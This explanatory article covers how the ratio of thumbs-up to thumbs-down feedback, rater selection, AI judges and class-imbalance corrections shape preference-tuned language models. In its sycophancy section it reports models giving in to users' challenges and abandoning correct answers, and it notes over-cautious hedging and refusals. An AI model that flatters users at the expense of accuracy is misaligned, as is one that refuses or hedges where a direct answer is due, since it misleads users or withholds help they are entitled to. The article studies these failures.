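# How the ratio of approving to disapproving feedback shapes what preference-tuned models learn

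## How language models are tuned on approval and disapproval

Preference tuning is the stage of a language model's training in which developers use judgements of its responses to make approved responses more likely and disapproved ones less likely. The judgements come from people or other models. Many are the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give a chatbot's answers, and users rarely give the two in equal numbers. The effect of this imbalance on the model depends on how developers use the judgements in training.

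### The training pipeline

Training starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. This is by far the longest stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a fully open family of models, puts it at about 47 of the 56 days that the 32-billion-parameter model took. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy (an example from Lambert's 2025 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

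Supervised fine-tuning teaches the base model to respond to instructions. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses.

Preference tuning then works on responses the model could already produce. It relies on the fact, noted by Lambert, that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe. The researchers, at OpenAI, hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned a language model on data covering some 13,000 prompts. The contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for each of another 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts how people would judge a response. Finally, they had the language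 model answer 31,000 prompts and used reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's scores for its answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Most recent pipelines add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the outcome, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, places it after preference tuning, as do Ettinger and colleagues. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.1 on a subset of their benchmarks after fine-tuning, 72.7 after preference tuning and 74.1 after the verifiable stage. Laboratories now vary the order and repeat stages many times. Verifiable rewards don't depend on anyone's approval, so the balance of thumbs-up and thumbs-down matters mainly in the preference stage, which Lambert describes as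 largely about style and hard-to-quantify preferences.

### The policy, the reference model and the penalty for drift

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the model under training is the policy, written $\pi$. It is a probability distribution: $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model as it stood when preference tuning began, usually straight after supervised fine-tuning. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

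$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. To estimate it, one samples responses from the policy and averages $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The result is zero when the two models agree and large when the policy favours responses to which the reference model gave almost no probability. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of drift. A large $\beta$ holds the policy close to its starting point; a small one lets it chase reward. The penalty is there because a reward model is only accurate on text like the text it learned from, and because a policy without the penalty can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. Most RLHF implementations still include it in 2026, according to Lambert.

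The log ratio inside that average has a use of its own. Multiplied by $\beta$, it is the implicit reward of a response:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

A response's implicit reward is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was at the start, and negative if training has made it less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling a response's probability gives it an implicit reward of about 0.07.

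### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, with a mark on the better one. To turn such marks into numbers, most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

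Ouyang and colleagues fitted their reward model to comparisons by assuming that the gap between two responses' rewards determines how likely a rater is to prefer one over the other. If the rewards are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either response. If the gap is 1, the rater picks the response with the higher reward 73% of the time, and if it is 3, 95% of the time.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that the separate reward model was unnecessary. The RLHF objective has a known best solution, which is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives the implicit reward plus one more term:

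$$r(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant, and no one can compute it in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss that anyone can compute from the two models' probabilities. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the DPO loss is

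$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. At the first step the policy equals the reference model, both implicit rewards are zero, and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. The gradient of the loss has one term that pushes the probability of the chosen response up and another that pushes that of the rejected response down. A single coefficient, $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$, multiplies both pushes; it is large for pairs that the policy still orders wrongly and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. The loss depends only on that margin, though, and Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, the rejected response's by more.

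Pairs therefore fix the ratio at one to one. A dataset of $n$ pairs holds $n$ chosen and $n$ rejected responses, and the shared coefficient gives the two members of each pair equal weight. The cancelling of $Z(x)$ is one case of a more general result. Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. A generous rater and a harsh one who rank two answers the same way produce the same label. A pair therefore carries no information about absolute quality, and the chosen answer may be wrong but less so than the rejected one.

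### Single judgements

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to one response to one prompt, and labels the two together as an approved or disapproved example. The approved and disapproved examples need not share any prompts, which *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) presents as the advantage of this kind of data over preference pairs. Deployed products also produce it naturally, since a user normally sees one answer at a time.

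Designers partly decide what counts as approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on "Love Reactions", a heart emoji that users can put on a response, and lists other possible signals, including whether the user continues the conversation or returns the next day. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) started from helpfulness scores and treated a 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. If they had also counted a 4 as a thumbs-up, the share of approved examples would have been higher for the same responses.

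Their loss shows how such labels enter training. Leaving aside a correction for mismatched prompts, it adds up

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y) - \delta\big) \ \text{ for approved examples,} \qquad -\log \sigma\big(\delta - \hat r(x,y)\big) \ \text{ for disapproved ones}$$

Here $\delta$ is a reference point, the level above which an implicit reward counts as good. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces the other widely used method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also compares each example with a reference point but uses a differently shaped loss. In both methods, each example contributes its own term to the loss, and an approved example need not have a disapproved counterpart for the same prompt. The data can therefore contain any number of approvals and disapprovals, and a rater's generosity no longer cancels out, because a generous rater adds more approvals.

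Jung and colleagues connected the two kinds of data by proving that, on paired data, the sum of the two terms is always greater than the DPO loss. Training that lowers the sum therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. However, the proof averages both terms over the same prompts, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users do not come matched by prompt.

Datasets of either kind also differ in where the responses came from. On-policy data are responses sampled from the current model, while off-policy data come from an older version or a different model. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use "on-policy" loosely, for responses from the current family of models. A chatbot's feedback log is on-policy when users create it and becomes more off-policy as training changes the model. The share of approving feedback in the log doesn't change, even if users would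 now approve of far more or far fewer of the model's answers.

### Three meanings of "ratio"

Suppose a chatbot's users have rated 1,000 answers, 900 with a thumbs-up and 100 with a thumbs-down. The approval share $p$, the fraction of labelled examples that are approved, is 0.9. People who call such data "nine to one" may mean any of three things.

One is the count of labels, $n_D = 900$ approved against $n_U = 100$ disapproved. (The subscripts stand for desirable and undesirable, the terms that Ethayarajh and colleagues use.)

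A developer can also change the ratio by weighting the labels in the loss, multiplying the loss of each approved example by $\lambda_D$ and that of each disapproved example by $\lambda_U$. With $n_D$ approved and $n_U$ disapproved examples, the weighted ratio is $(\lambda_D n_D) / (\lambda_U n_U)$. If approvals outnumber disapprovals 9 to 1, this ratio is 9 when both weights are 1, and falls to 1 when $\lambda_U$ is raised to 9, with no change in the feedback. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the approved examples in a balanced dataset, which changed the counts from 1:1 to 1:10. They set $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 and $\lambda_U$ to 1, so approval still outweighed disapproval by 1.33 to 1.

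The last is the approval share within one kind of prompt. Jung and colleagues imagine a model that writes well and codes badly, so that its thumbs-up come mostly from writing prompts and its thumbs-down mostly from coding prompts. Suppose that the 1,000 ratings divide like this:

| Kind of prompt | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Approval share | Weighted ratio with $\lambda_D = 1$, $\lambda_U = 9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
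| Writing | 790 | 10 | 99% | 8.8 |
| Coding | 110 | 90 | 55% | 0.14 |
| All | 900 | 100 | 90% | 1.0 |

The class weight balances approval and disapproval in the dataset as a whole (the bottom row), but not within each type of prompt. Approval still outweighs disapproval by almost nine to one on writing prompts. On coding prompts, where users were close to evenly split, disapproval now outweighs approval by more than seven to one.

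### The ratio, or what the labels go with

Most worries about lopsided feedback concern two failures, sycophancy and over-caution. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o did this so conspicuously in April 2025 that it made the news. Over-caution is refusing, hedging or staying silent when a direct answer would have been right. Ouyang and colleagues already listed long, hedging answers to simple questions among their model's faults. A natural guess is that feedback makes models sycophantic when it is mostly approving and over-cautious when it is mostly disapproving.

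How often users approve of a chatbot's answers is separate from whether they approve more often when it agrees with them. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 rated answers and agreed with the user in 500 of them. If the agreeing answers and the others each received 450 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down, agreement does not predict approval. If the agreeing answers received 490 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, while the others received 410 and 90, agreement does predict approval, and training would tend to increase it. The overall ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down is nine to one in both cases. The same association could also appear in a dataset with equal numbers of each.

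Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, show how the association between a trait and approval can change a model's behavior while the ratio of approval to disapproval stays fixed. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, challenged the answers with replies such as "That's wrong!", and counted how often a model abandoned its right answer. An Olmo 3 model did so about 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers then trained it with DPO on pairs in which every chosen response came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and every rejected one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to such challenges. After this training, the Olmo model's rate rose to 35%. When the researchers instead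 made the small model's responses the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

Every pair contained one approved and one rejected response, so the number of approvals cannot explain the difference. A lesson that a reader would spot in the text cannot explain it either. In the full preference dataset for that Olmo model, the researchers found only 11 conversations in which a user corrected a fact, and none in which the assistant gave up a correct answer. The trait was associated with approval because the model that wrote the chosen responses happened to have it.

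This shows that traits correlated with approval can change behaviour a lot while the ratio stays constant, but not whether changing the ratio alone can do the same. A test would hold the chatbot's responses and the correlation between agreement and approval fixed, and change only the number of thumbs-up per thumbs-down.

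## Why real feedback is lopsided

If a chatbot's answers satisfy its users 70% of the time, the approval share in its feedback data could still be 90%, or 40%. That share depends on which users respond, how strict they are, and what the developers count as approval.

### Published figures

Few developers publish how many approvals and disapprovals their systems receive, but figures are available for two small deployments. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) covers a tool that comments on research papers and lets users vote each comment up or down. *ClinQueryAgent* (Boyle, Dranfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat assistant that turns questions from National Health Service staff in England into searches of patient records. In both cases, about six in ten ratings were approving.

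| System | Shown to users | Rated | Approving | Disapproving | Approval share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper-review tool | 27,587 comments | 690 (2.5%) | 407 | 283 | 59% |
| NHS query assistant | 354 chats | 47 (13%) | 29 | 18 | 62% |

With only 47 ratings, sampling error alone could move the NHS figure by about 14 percentage points either way.

The companies behind the largest chatbots do not appear to publish the share of user ratings that are positive. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant that Google's own developers use. Over nine weeks, 372 developers sent it about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%, but the paper doesn't report how many ratings were thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta's researchers report that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages receive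 a Love Reaction, but they removed the live rates from their charts. Anthropic computed a thumbs-up share for Claude in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), but shows the baseline as a dashed line without a number.

OpenAI estimated ChatGPT users' satisfaction by running an automated classifier over their follow-up messages, looking for signs that they were satisfied or dissatisfied with the previous answer. In late 2024 the classifier found about three good interactions for every bad one, and by July 2025 it found more than four. The ratio was above seven for self-expression, 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for multimedia.

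Studies of follow-up messages elsewhere found the opposite skew. Nam and colleagues had a language model rate the sentiment of the Google developers' messages. The model rated about 7% negative and 1% positive, which would give an approval share of roughly one in eight. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports hand-labelled data from LMSYS and WildChat, two public collections of chatbot conversations, in which later messages often contain negative feedback and rarely contain praise.

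Differences in users, tasks and definitions of satisfaction may each explain part of this gap. OpenAI has not disclosed its classifier's instructions, and people found the category hard to apply. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on OpenAI's figures, reports agreement between human annotators of κ = 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two researchers who hand-checked the Google messages reached 0.72.

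### Who responds

When response rates are this low, the approval share can depend heavily on which users choose to rate. Suppose the chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 700 of them satisfy the user. If 27 satisfied users click thumbs-up and 3 dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the approval share is 90%. If 14 satisfied and 21 dissatisfied users click, it is 40%. In both cases only about 3% of answers get a rating, much as in the paper-review tool.

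More generally, let $\theta$ be the true satisfaction rate, and suppose that a fraction $a$ of satisfied users and a fraction $b$ of dissatisfied users respond. The approval share is then

$$p = \frac{\theta a}{\theta a + (1-\theta)\, b}$$

Only the ratio of $a$ to $b$ matters, so doubling both response rates would not bring the share any closer to the truth, but getting nearly everyone to respond would. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers asked 11 participants for feedback on each completed analysis and received 96 reports from 111 conversations. A company with millions of casual users can't expect such a high response rate.

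Casual users seem to give feedback mainly after very good or very bad interactions. ZenML's *Scaling User Feedback Analysis with LLM-Powered Classification and Clustering* (2026), a second-hand summary of a talk by an OpenAI employee, reports this pattern for most ChatGPT feedback. Whether the feedback skews toward approval or disapproval depends on how many interactions fall at each end.

Users' reasons for responding also affect the ratio. Nam and colleagues suggest that developers complained to the coding assistant to get a better answer and had nothing to gain from praising it. A thumbs-down doesn't fix the answer, so dissatisfied users have less reason to click it than to type a correction. This may be why follow-up messages at Google were so much more negative than the votes in the two small deployments. According to ZenML, OpenAI now also infers feedback from user behaviour, for example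 by counting "No, that's wrong" as disapproval, which has increased the volume of feedback two to three times. If most of the added feedback is corrections, it lowers the approval share even though the model hasn't changed.

Approval also clusters around certain topics. Meta's researchers found that Love Reactions were concentrated in "AI bonding", recommendations and personal writing, and that people often used them to end a conversation warmly. Users seldom sent one after a refusal, even a correct one. As a result, the reward model that Meta trained on these reactions sometimes penalised valid refusals, and filtering the data with a safety classifier helped only a little. In LMSYS and WildChat, the prompts whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts.

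Less is known about who gives feedback. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 people who had given feedback on ChatGPT (*Constraining Participation*, 2024). More than three quarters were under 35, and 63% were men. The survey didn't include users who gave no feedback, and most of ChatGPT's early users were men, so the share of men may only reflect who was using ChatGPT.

Dissatisfied users may also leave. In Meta's data, a 10-point rise in the thumbs-down rate on a user's first day was associated with 7% lower odds that the user was still active in the second week, and the same rise in the thumbs-up rate with 5% higher odds. Nam and colleagues found a weak correlation (0.15) between positive sentiment and continued use. These are only correlations, but if unhappy users leave sooner, a log collected over months will contain too many ratings from people who like the product.

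### How people rate

Even if everyone responded, raters would differ in how readily they approve. Survey researchers call the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says "acquiescence". They detect it by checking whether a person agrees with both a claim and its opposite, such as "The answer was clear" and "The answer was confusing". Asking annotators "Was this answer helpful?" invites the same tendency, which raises the share of approving feedback. Acquiescence is different from a preference for answers that agree with the rater's own views. That preference is relevant to sycophancy.

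Leniency and severity are differences in standards. Psychometricians, who study measurement by tests and ratings, often give each rater a severity $s$ and each answer a quality $q$, and write

$$P(\text{approve}) = \sigma(q - s)$$

with the same function $\sigma$ as in the Bradley–Terry model. An average rater ($s = 0$) approves an answer of quality 0 half the time. A lenient rater with $s = -1$ approves it 73% of the time, and a severe one with $s = 1$ only 27% of the time.

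To estimate how harshly each person rates, researchers need several people to rate some of the same answers. Contractors can do this, but chatbot users almost never see the same answer, so researchers can't tell from the ratings whether a user is lenient or happened to get good answers. Differences in answer quality would average out if users received answers at random, but people choose what to ask. If programmers are stricter than people who want help with a poem, coding answers will look worse than they are.

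In online shops, many products get mostly five-star ratings, a smaller number of one-star ratings, and few in between. Buyers choose products they expect to like, and those with lukewarm opinions often don't post a review. Chatbot users also choose their product, so a similar pattern is plausible, but the shares of 59% and 62% in the two small deployments suggest that it is not inevitable.

### What counts as approval

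The same rater can label the same answer differently under different instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A rater following these instructions could approve a useful answer to a dangerous request when labelling training data and reject it in the final evaluation.

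*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows how large such an effect can be. Experts labelled comments that six language models had written on high-school students' faulty Python programs. They counted a comment as valid if it identified a problem, suggested a fix, proposed a stylistic improvement or merely explained the code. By this standard, 93.5% of GPT-4o's comments were valid. If the experts had accepted only comments about actual problems and fixes, the figure would have been 72.6%, and the other five models' figures would have been 12 to 17 points lower.

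When raters give scores, the developer's cutoff for approval also affects the balance of approvals and disapprovals. Jung and colleagues counted only a score of 5 as approval, using scores from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored other models' responses. For GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses, approvals and disapprovals were roughly balanced on three chat-style sources of prompts (UltraChat, ShareGPT and Evol-Instruct). Approvals were much rarer on question-answering tasks and on FLAN, a collection of conventional language tasks.

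Suppose, for example, that 50% of chat answers score 5 and 40% score 4, while 20% of question-answering answers score 5 and 55% score 4. A cutoff of 5 gives approval shares of 50% for chat and 20% for question answering. Lowering the cutoff to 4 raises those shares to 90% and 75%. No single cutoff balances both kinds of prompt, which is why some training methods also correct for the prompt.

Developers can also set the share of approving feedback directly. Meta's researchers treated every message without a Love Reaction as a negative example, so approvals would have made up about 0.1% of their data. They sampled approved messages more heavily to raise that share to 10% of a million training examples, about 100 times the rate in the product.

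### AI judges that approve too readily

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to judge responses. Jain and colleagues had 14 models mark the programming comments as valid or invalid and compared their verdicts with the experts'. Most of the judges approved more than 96% of the valid comments (the true-positive rate, or TPR) but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones (the true-negative rate, or TNR).

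Overall accuracy can be high despite this failure when few comments are invalid, and only about 7.5% of these were. A judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% would agree with the experts on about 91% of the comments. A judge that approved everything would agree slightly more often, on 92.5%.

The approval share that a judge reports has two parts, the good answers that it correctly approves and the bad answers that it lets through:

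$$p = \theta \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{TNR})$$

If a chatbot's true satisfaction rate is 70%, a judge with the rates above would estimate it at $0.7 \times 0.96 + 0.3 \times 0.75$, or about 90%.

Not all AI judges are lenient. In the programming study, the judges' estimates for one model, Qwen Coder Plus, ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%, against the experts' 92.8%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research in which AI essay graders gave lower scores than people did and penalised minor errors that people discounted. The direction of the error can also depend on how good the answers are. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. Such a judge overstates the share of correct answers when the true share is below 75% and understates it when the true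 share is above that.

A judge can also approve a realistic share of answers while mislabeling many of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest true negative rate of the 14 judges, 53.5%, and the lowest true positive rate, 83.8%. If 70% of the answers it judged were good, it would approve about 73% of all answers. But it would reject 16% of the good answers and approve 46% of the bad ones, and these errors would nearly cancel in the total.

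If developers know a judge's two rates, they can solve the equation for the true share:

$$\theta = \frac{p - (1-\text{TNR})}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1}$$

Estimating those rates requires human labels, and a weak judge makes the result sensitive to small errors. With a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, the denominator is 0.21, so an error of one point in $p$ becomes an error of almost five points in $\theta$. Jain and colleagues did better by fitting the rates of all 14 judges together, using human labels for five of the models that wrote comments. Their largest error was 1.2%.

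Such a correction fixes the estimated share but doesn't change the individual labels used in training. Voting improves those labels only a little. In Jain and colleagues' tests, a simple majority vote of 14 judges had a true negative rate of 19.2%. Rejecting any comment that at least 4 judges rejected raised the rate to 30.9%, but more than two thirds of the bad comments were still accepted.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) corrects the training loss instead. The AI judge relabels a small set of examples that people have already labelled, and the method measures how much the loss differs between the two sets of labels. It then subtracts this difference from the loss on the much larger AI-labelled set, after adjusting for differences in how the responses were generated. The paper notes that mixing in a few human labels does not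 generally remove the bias. The method uses preference pairs, where a judge's general leniency cancels out, so it addresses other biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

### When silence is not disapproval

Some signals of approval have no negative counterpart. A user who copies an answer probably found it useful, but a user who doesn't may have disliked it or may have read it and needed nothing more. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 answers satisfy their users, who copy 400 of them, and that users copy none of the others. A developer who counts every uncopied answer as disapproved gets an approval share of 40% instead of 70% and labels 300 satisfying answers as bad.

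*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this problem called ImplicitRM. It assumes that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are also "active", meaning inclined to copy answers they like. This sorts the answers into four groups. The last column continues the example, where 57% of dissatisfied users are also active.

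| Group | Satisfied? | Active? | Copied? | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes | 400 |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No | 300 |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No | 171 |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No | 129 |

The developer can identify only the first group. The other three look the same in the log, and half of the answers in them were satisfying.

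ImplicitRM trains two small networks on top of a frozen language model. For each prompt and response, one estimates the probability $\hat Y$ that the user is satisfied, and the other the probability $\hat T$ that the user is active. Leaving out a small constant that stabilises the calculation, the chance that an uncopied answer was satisfying after all is

$$\frac{\hat Y (1-\hat T)}{1 - \hat Y \hat T}$$

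With $\hat Y = 0.7$ and $\hat T = 0.57$, this comes to 0.5, so the uncopied answer counts in the loss as half approved and half disapproved. Training alternates between estimating these probabilities and updating the two networks.

The estimate of activity, $\hat T$, matters because people copy some kinds of answer more than others. They may paste a factual answer into a document but rarely copy a reply in casual conversation. An uncopied answer has only a 19% chance of having satisfied the user if $\hat T$ is 0.9, but a 68% chance if $\hat T$ is 0.1, which is close to the model's starting estimate of 70%.

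Wang and colleagues proved that their loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on users' true preferences, provided that the group probabilities are correct. This condition is hard to meet because the log shows only the product of satisfaction and activity. A copy rate of 40% could come from 70% satisfaction with 57% activity or from 50% satisfaction with 80% activity. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the right split.

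The experiments simulated feedback using three datasets with explicit labels. The researchers assigned each example a probability that a user would act, kept an approval visible only if the simulated user acted, and left all other examples unlabelled. They then tested how well reward models recovered the original labels, using $R^2$, the proportion of the variation in the labels that a model explains.

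| Dataset | Silence counted as disapproval | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement came from no longer treating silence as disapproval, and several older methods also avoid doing so. The benefit was largest when users seldom acted. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the naive approach was about 0.65 when 10% of satisfied users acted and about 0.10 when 90% did.

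Better reward models also led to safer policies. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model against each reward model and tested the resulting policies on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored their safety at 0.84 with the naive reward model, 0.91 with the best rival and 0.93 with ImplicitRM.

The simulation followed ImplicitRM's assumption that only satisfied users act, but real users may act for other reasons. In the paper-review tool, some users apparently marked comments as resolved to dismiss ones they disagreed with, not because they found them useful. Users resolved 41% of the comments they had voted down, compared with 24% of those they had voted up.

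## What class imbalance does to classifiers and reward models

A reward model that learns from judgements of single responses is a classifier that estimates, from a prompt and a response, the probability that a person would approve. Statisticians have long worked with classifiers whose two classes differ greatly in size, a problem they call class imbalance. It usually arises when they want to predict something rare, such as a war or a fraudulent payment. Some of their results apply to a feedback log with nine thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, while others depend on how long the model trains and how much data it trains on.

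### The intercept shift

Logistic regression, the simplest such classifier, gives each answer a score

$$z = b_0 + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + \dots$$

where each $x$ is a feature of the answer, such as its length. The estimated probability of approval is $\sigma(z)$, which makes $z$ the log odds: the logarithm of the probability of approval divided by the probability of disapproval. The slopes ($b_1$, $b_2$ and so on) set how much each feature matters. The intercept $b_0$ is the same for every answer.

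Suppose a developer keeps all 100 disapproved examples from the chatbot's log and a random 100 of the 900 approved ones. For any kind of answer, the ratio of approvals to disapprovals falls to one ninth of its earlier value. The log odds of approval therefore fall by $\log 9$, about 2.2, for every answer, so only the intercept has to change.

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give the general correction. If events make up a share $\tau$ of the population and $\bar y$ of the sample, one subtracts

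$$\log\left[\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\bar y}{1-\bar y}\right]$$

from the fitted intercept and leaves the slopes alone. Their data covered 303,814 pairings of countries in a given year, of which 1,042 were at war. A researcher could keep the wars and an equal number of peaceful pairings, fit the model, and subtract 5.67.

The same arithmetic applies when some users don't rate. In the earlier example, 27 of 700 satisfied users and 3 of 300 dissatisfied users clicked, so satisfied users were 3.9 times as likely to respond. A reward model trained on those clicks would overstate the log odds of approval by about 1.35 for every answer, but it could still learn correctly which features go with approval.

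This works only if selection depends on the label alone. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver-cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without the disease, because the patients also differ in how readily they seek health care. Similarly, chatbot users may be more likely to leave feedback when dissatisfied with a coding answer than when dissatisfied with a piece of writing. The upward shift would then be smaller for coding than for writing, and the model would rate coding answers too low compared with writing.

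The model also has to be correctly specified, meaning that the true log odds are a weighted sum of the features. If they aren't, the best-fitting slopes depend on where most of the examples lie, so changing the class shares changes the slopes as well as the intercept. King and Zeng note that weighting the examples can then work better than correcting the intercept, provided the sample is large.

Small numbers cause a separate problem. With only a handful of rare events, the sample is unlikely to include the least typical ones, so the model underestimates how widely such events range and gives them too low a probability. For a model with one feature whose slope is fixed at 1, King and Zeng put the resulting error in the intercept at roughly

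$$\frac{\bar\pi - 0.5}{n\,\bar\pi(1-\bar\pi)}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\bar\pi$ the average probability of the event. With 1,000 ratings and 10% disapproval, the error is about −0.004, which is negligible. With 100 ratings and 2% disapproval it is about −0.24, enough to cut the estimated odds of disapproval by a fifth. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, stresses that the number of rare cases matters and not their share: 20 events among 1,000 cases are a problem, while 2,000 among 100,000 are not, although both are 2%.

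### Costs and the cutoff

Developers often need a decision from a classifier as well as a probability, for example whether to keep an answer as training data. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the best cutoff from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let $g$ be the probability that an answer is good, $\lambda_U$ the cost of accepting a bad answer and $\lambda_D$ the cost of rejecting a good one. Accepting has an expected cost of $\lambda_U(1-g)$ and rejecting one of $\lambda_D\, g$. Accepting is therefore better when

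$$g > \frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_D + \lambda_U}$$

With equal costs, the cutoff is 0.5. The costs share symbols with the class weights because they have the same effect. A well-fitted classifier trained with weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ accepts the same answers as this test if it accepts every answer it scores above 0.5.

Balancing 900 approvals against 100 disapprovals takes $\lambda_U = 9\lambda_D$, which moves the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9, the average approval rate. Weights that balance the classes always put the cutoff at this average, so the classifier accepts an answer only if it is more likely than average to win approval. An answer that 80% of users would like is therefore classified as bad. This is sensible if accepting a bad answer does nine times as much harm as rejecting a good one, but the number of clicks of each kind doesn't show how much harm each error does.

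Elkan also proved that multiplying the number of disapproved examples by nine, without changing the mix among them, produces the same cutoff. Elkan nevertheless recommended training on the data as they are and moving the cutoff afterwards, because rebalancing barely changed what the standard methods of the time learned. The exception was the step that simplifies a decision tree, which could reduce the tree to a single rule that assigned everything to the common class. The advice predates today's neural networks, but the cutoff formula doesn't depend on the type of model.

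In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) moved a language model's cutoff this way. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as a critic that judges solutions to maths problems right or wrong. In one run, the critic earned 0.8 for recognising a wrong solution and 0.6 for recognising a right one. By the formula, it should then accept a solution only if the probability that it is right exceeds $0.8/1.4$, or 0.57. The solutions this critic accepted were more often right than those accepted by a critic trained on equal rewards, but it accepted fewer of the right solutions. Swapping the two rewards had the opposite effect.

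### Resampling, focal loss and logit adjustment

Resampling changes the data instead of the loss. Oversampling repeats examples of the rare class, and undersampling discards examples of the common one. Showing each disapproved example nine times has the same average effect on training as giving it a weight of 9, but spreads that effect over nine ordinary updates instead of one large one. Undersampling the chatbot's log would discard 800 of its 900 approvals, though this loses less information than the count suggests, because each additional example of the common class adds less. King and Zeng advise researchers who have to pay for data to collect at most about two to five times as many common cases as rare ones. Their advice is about collecting new data and doesn't justify discarding labels a developer already has.

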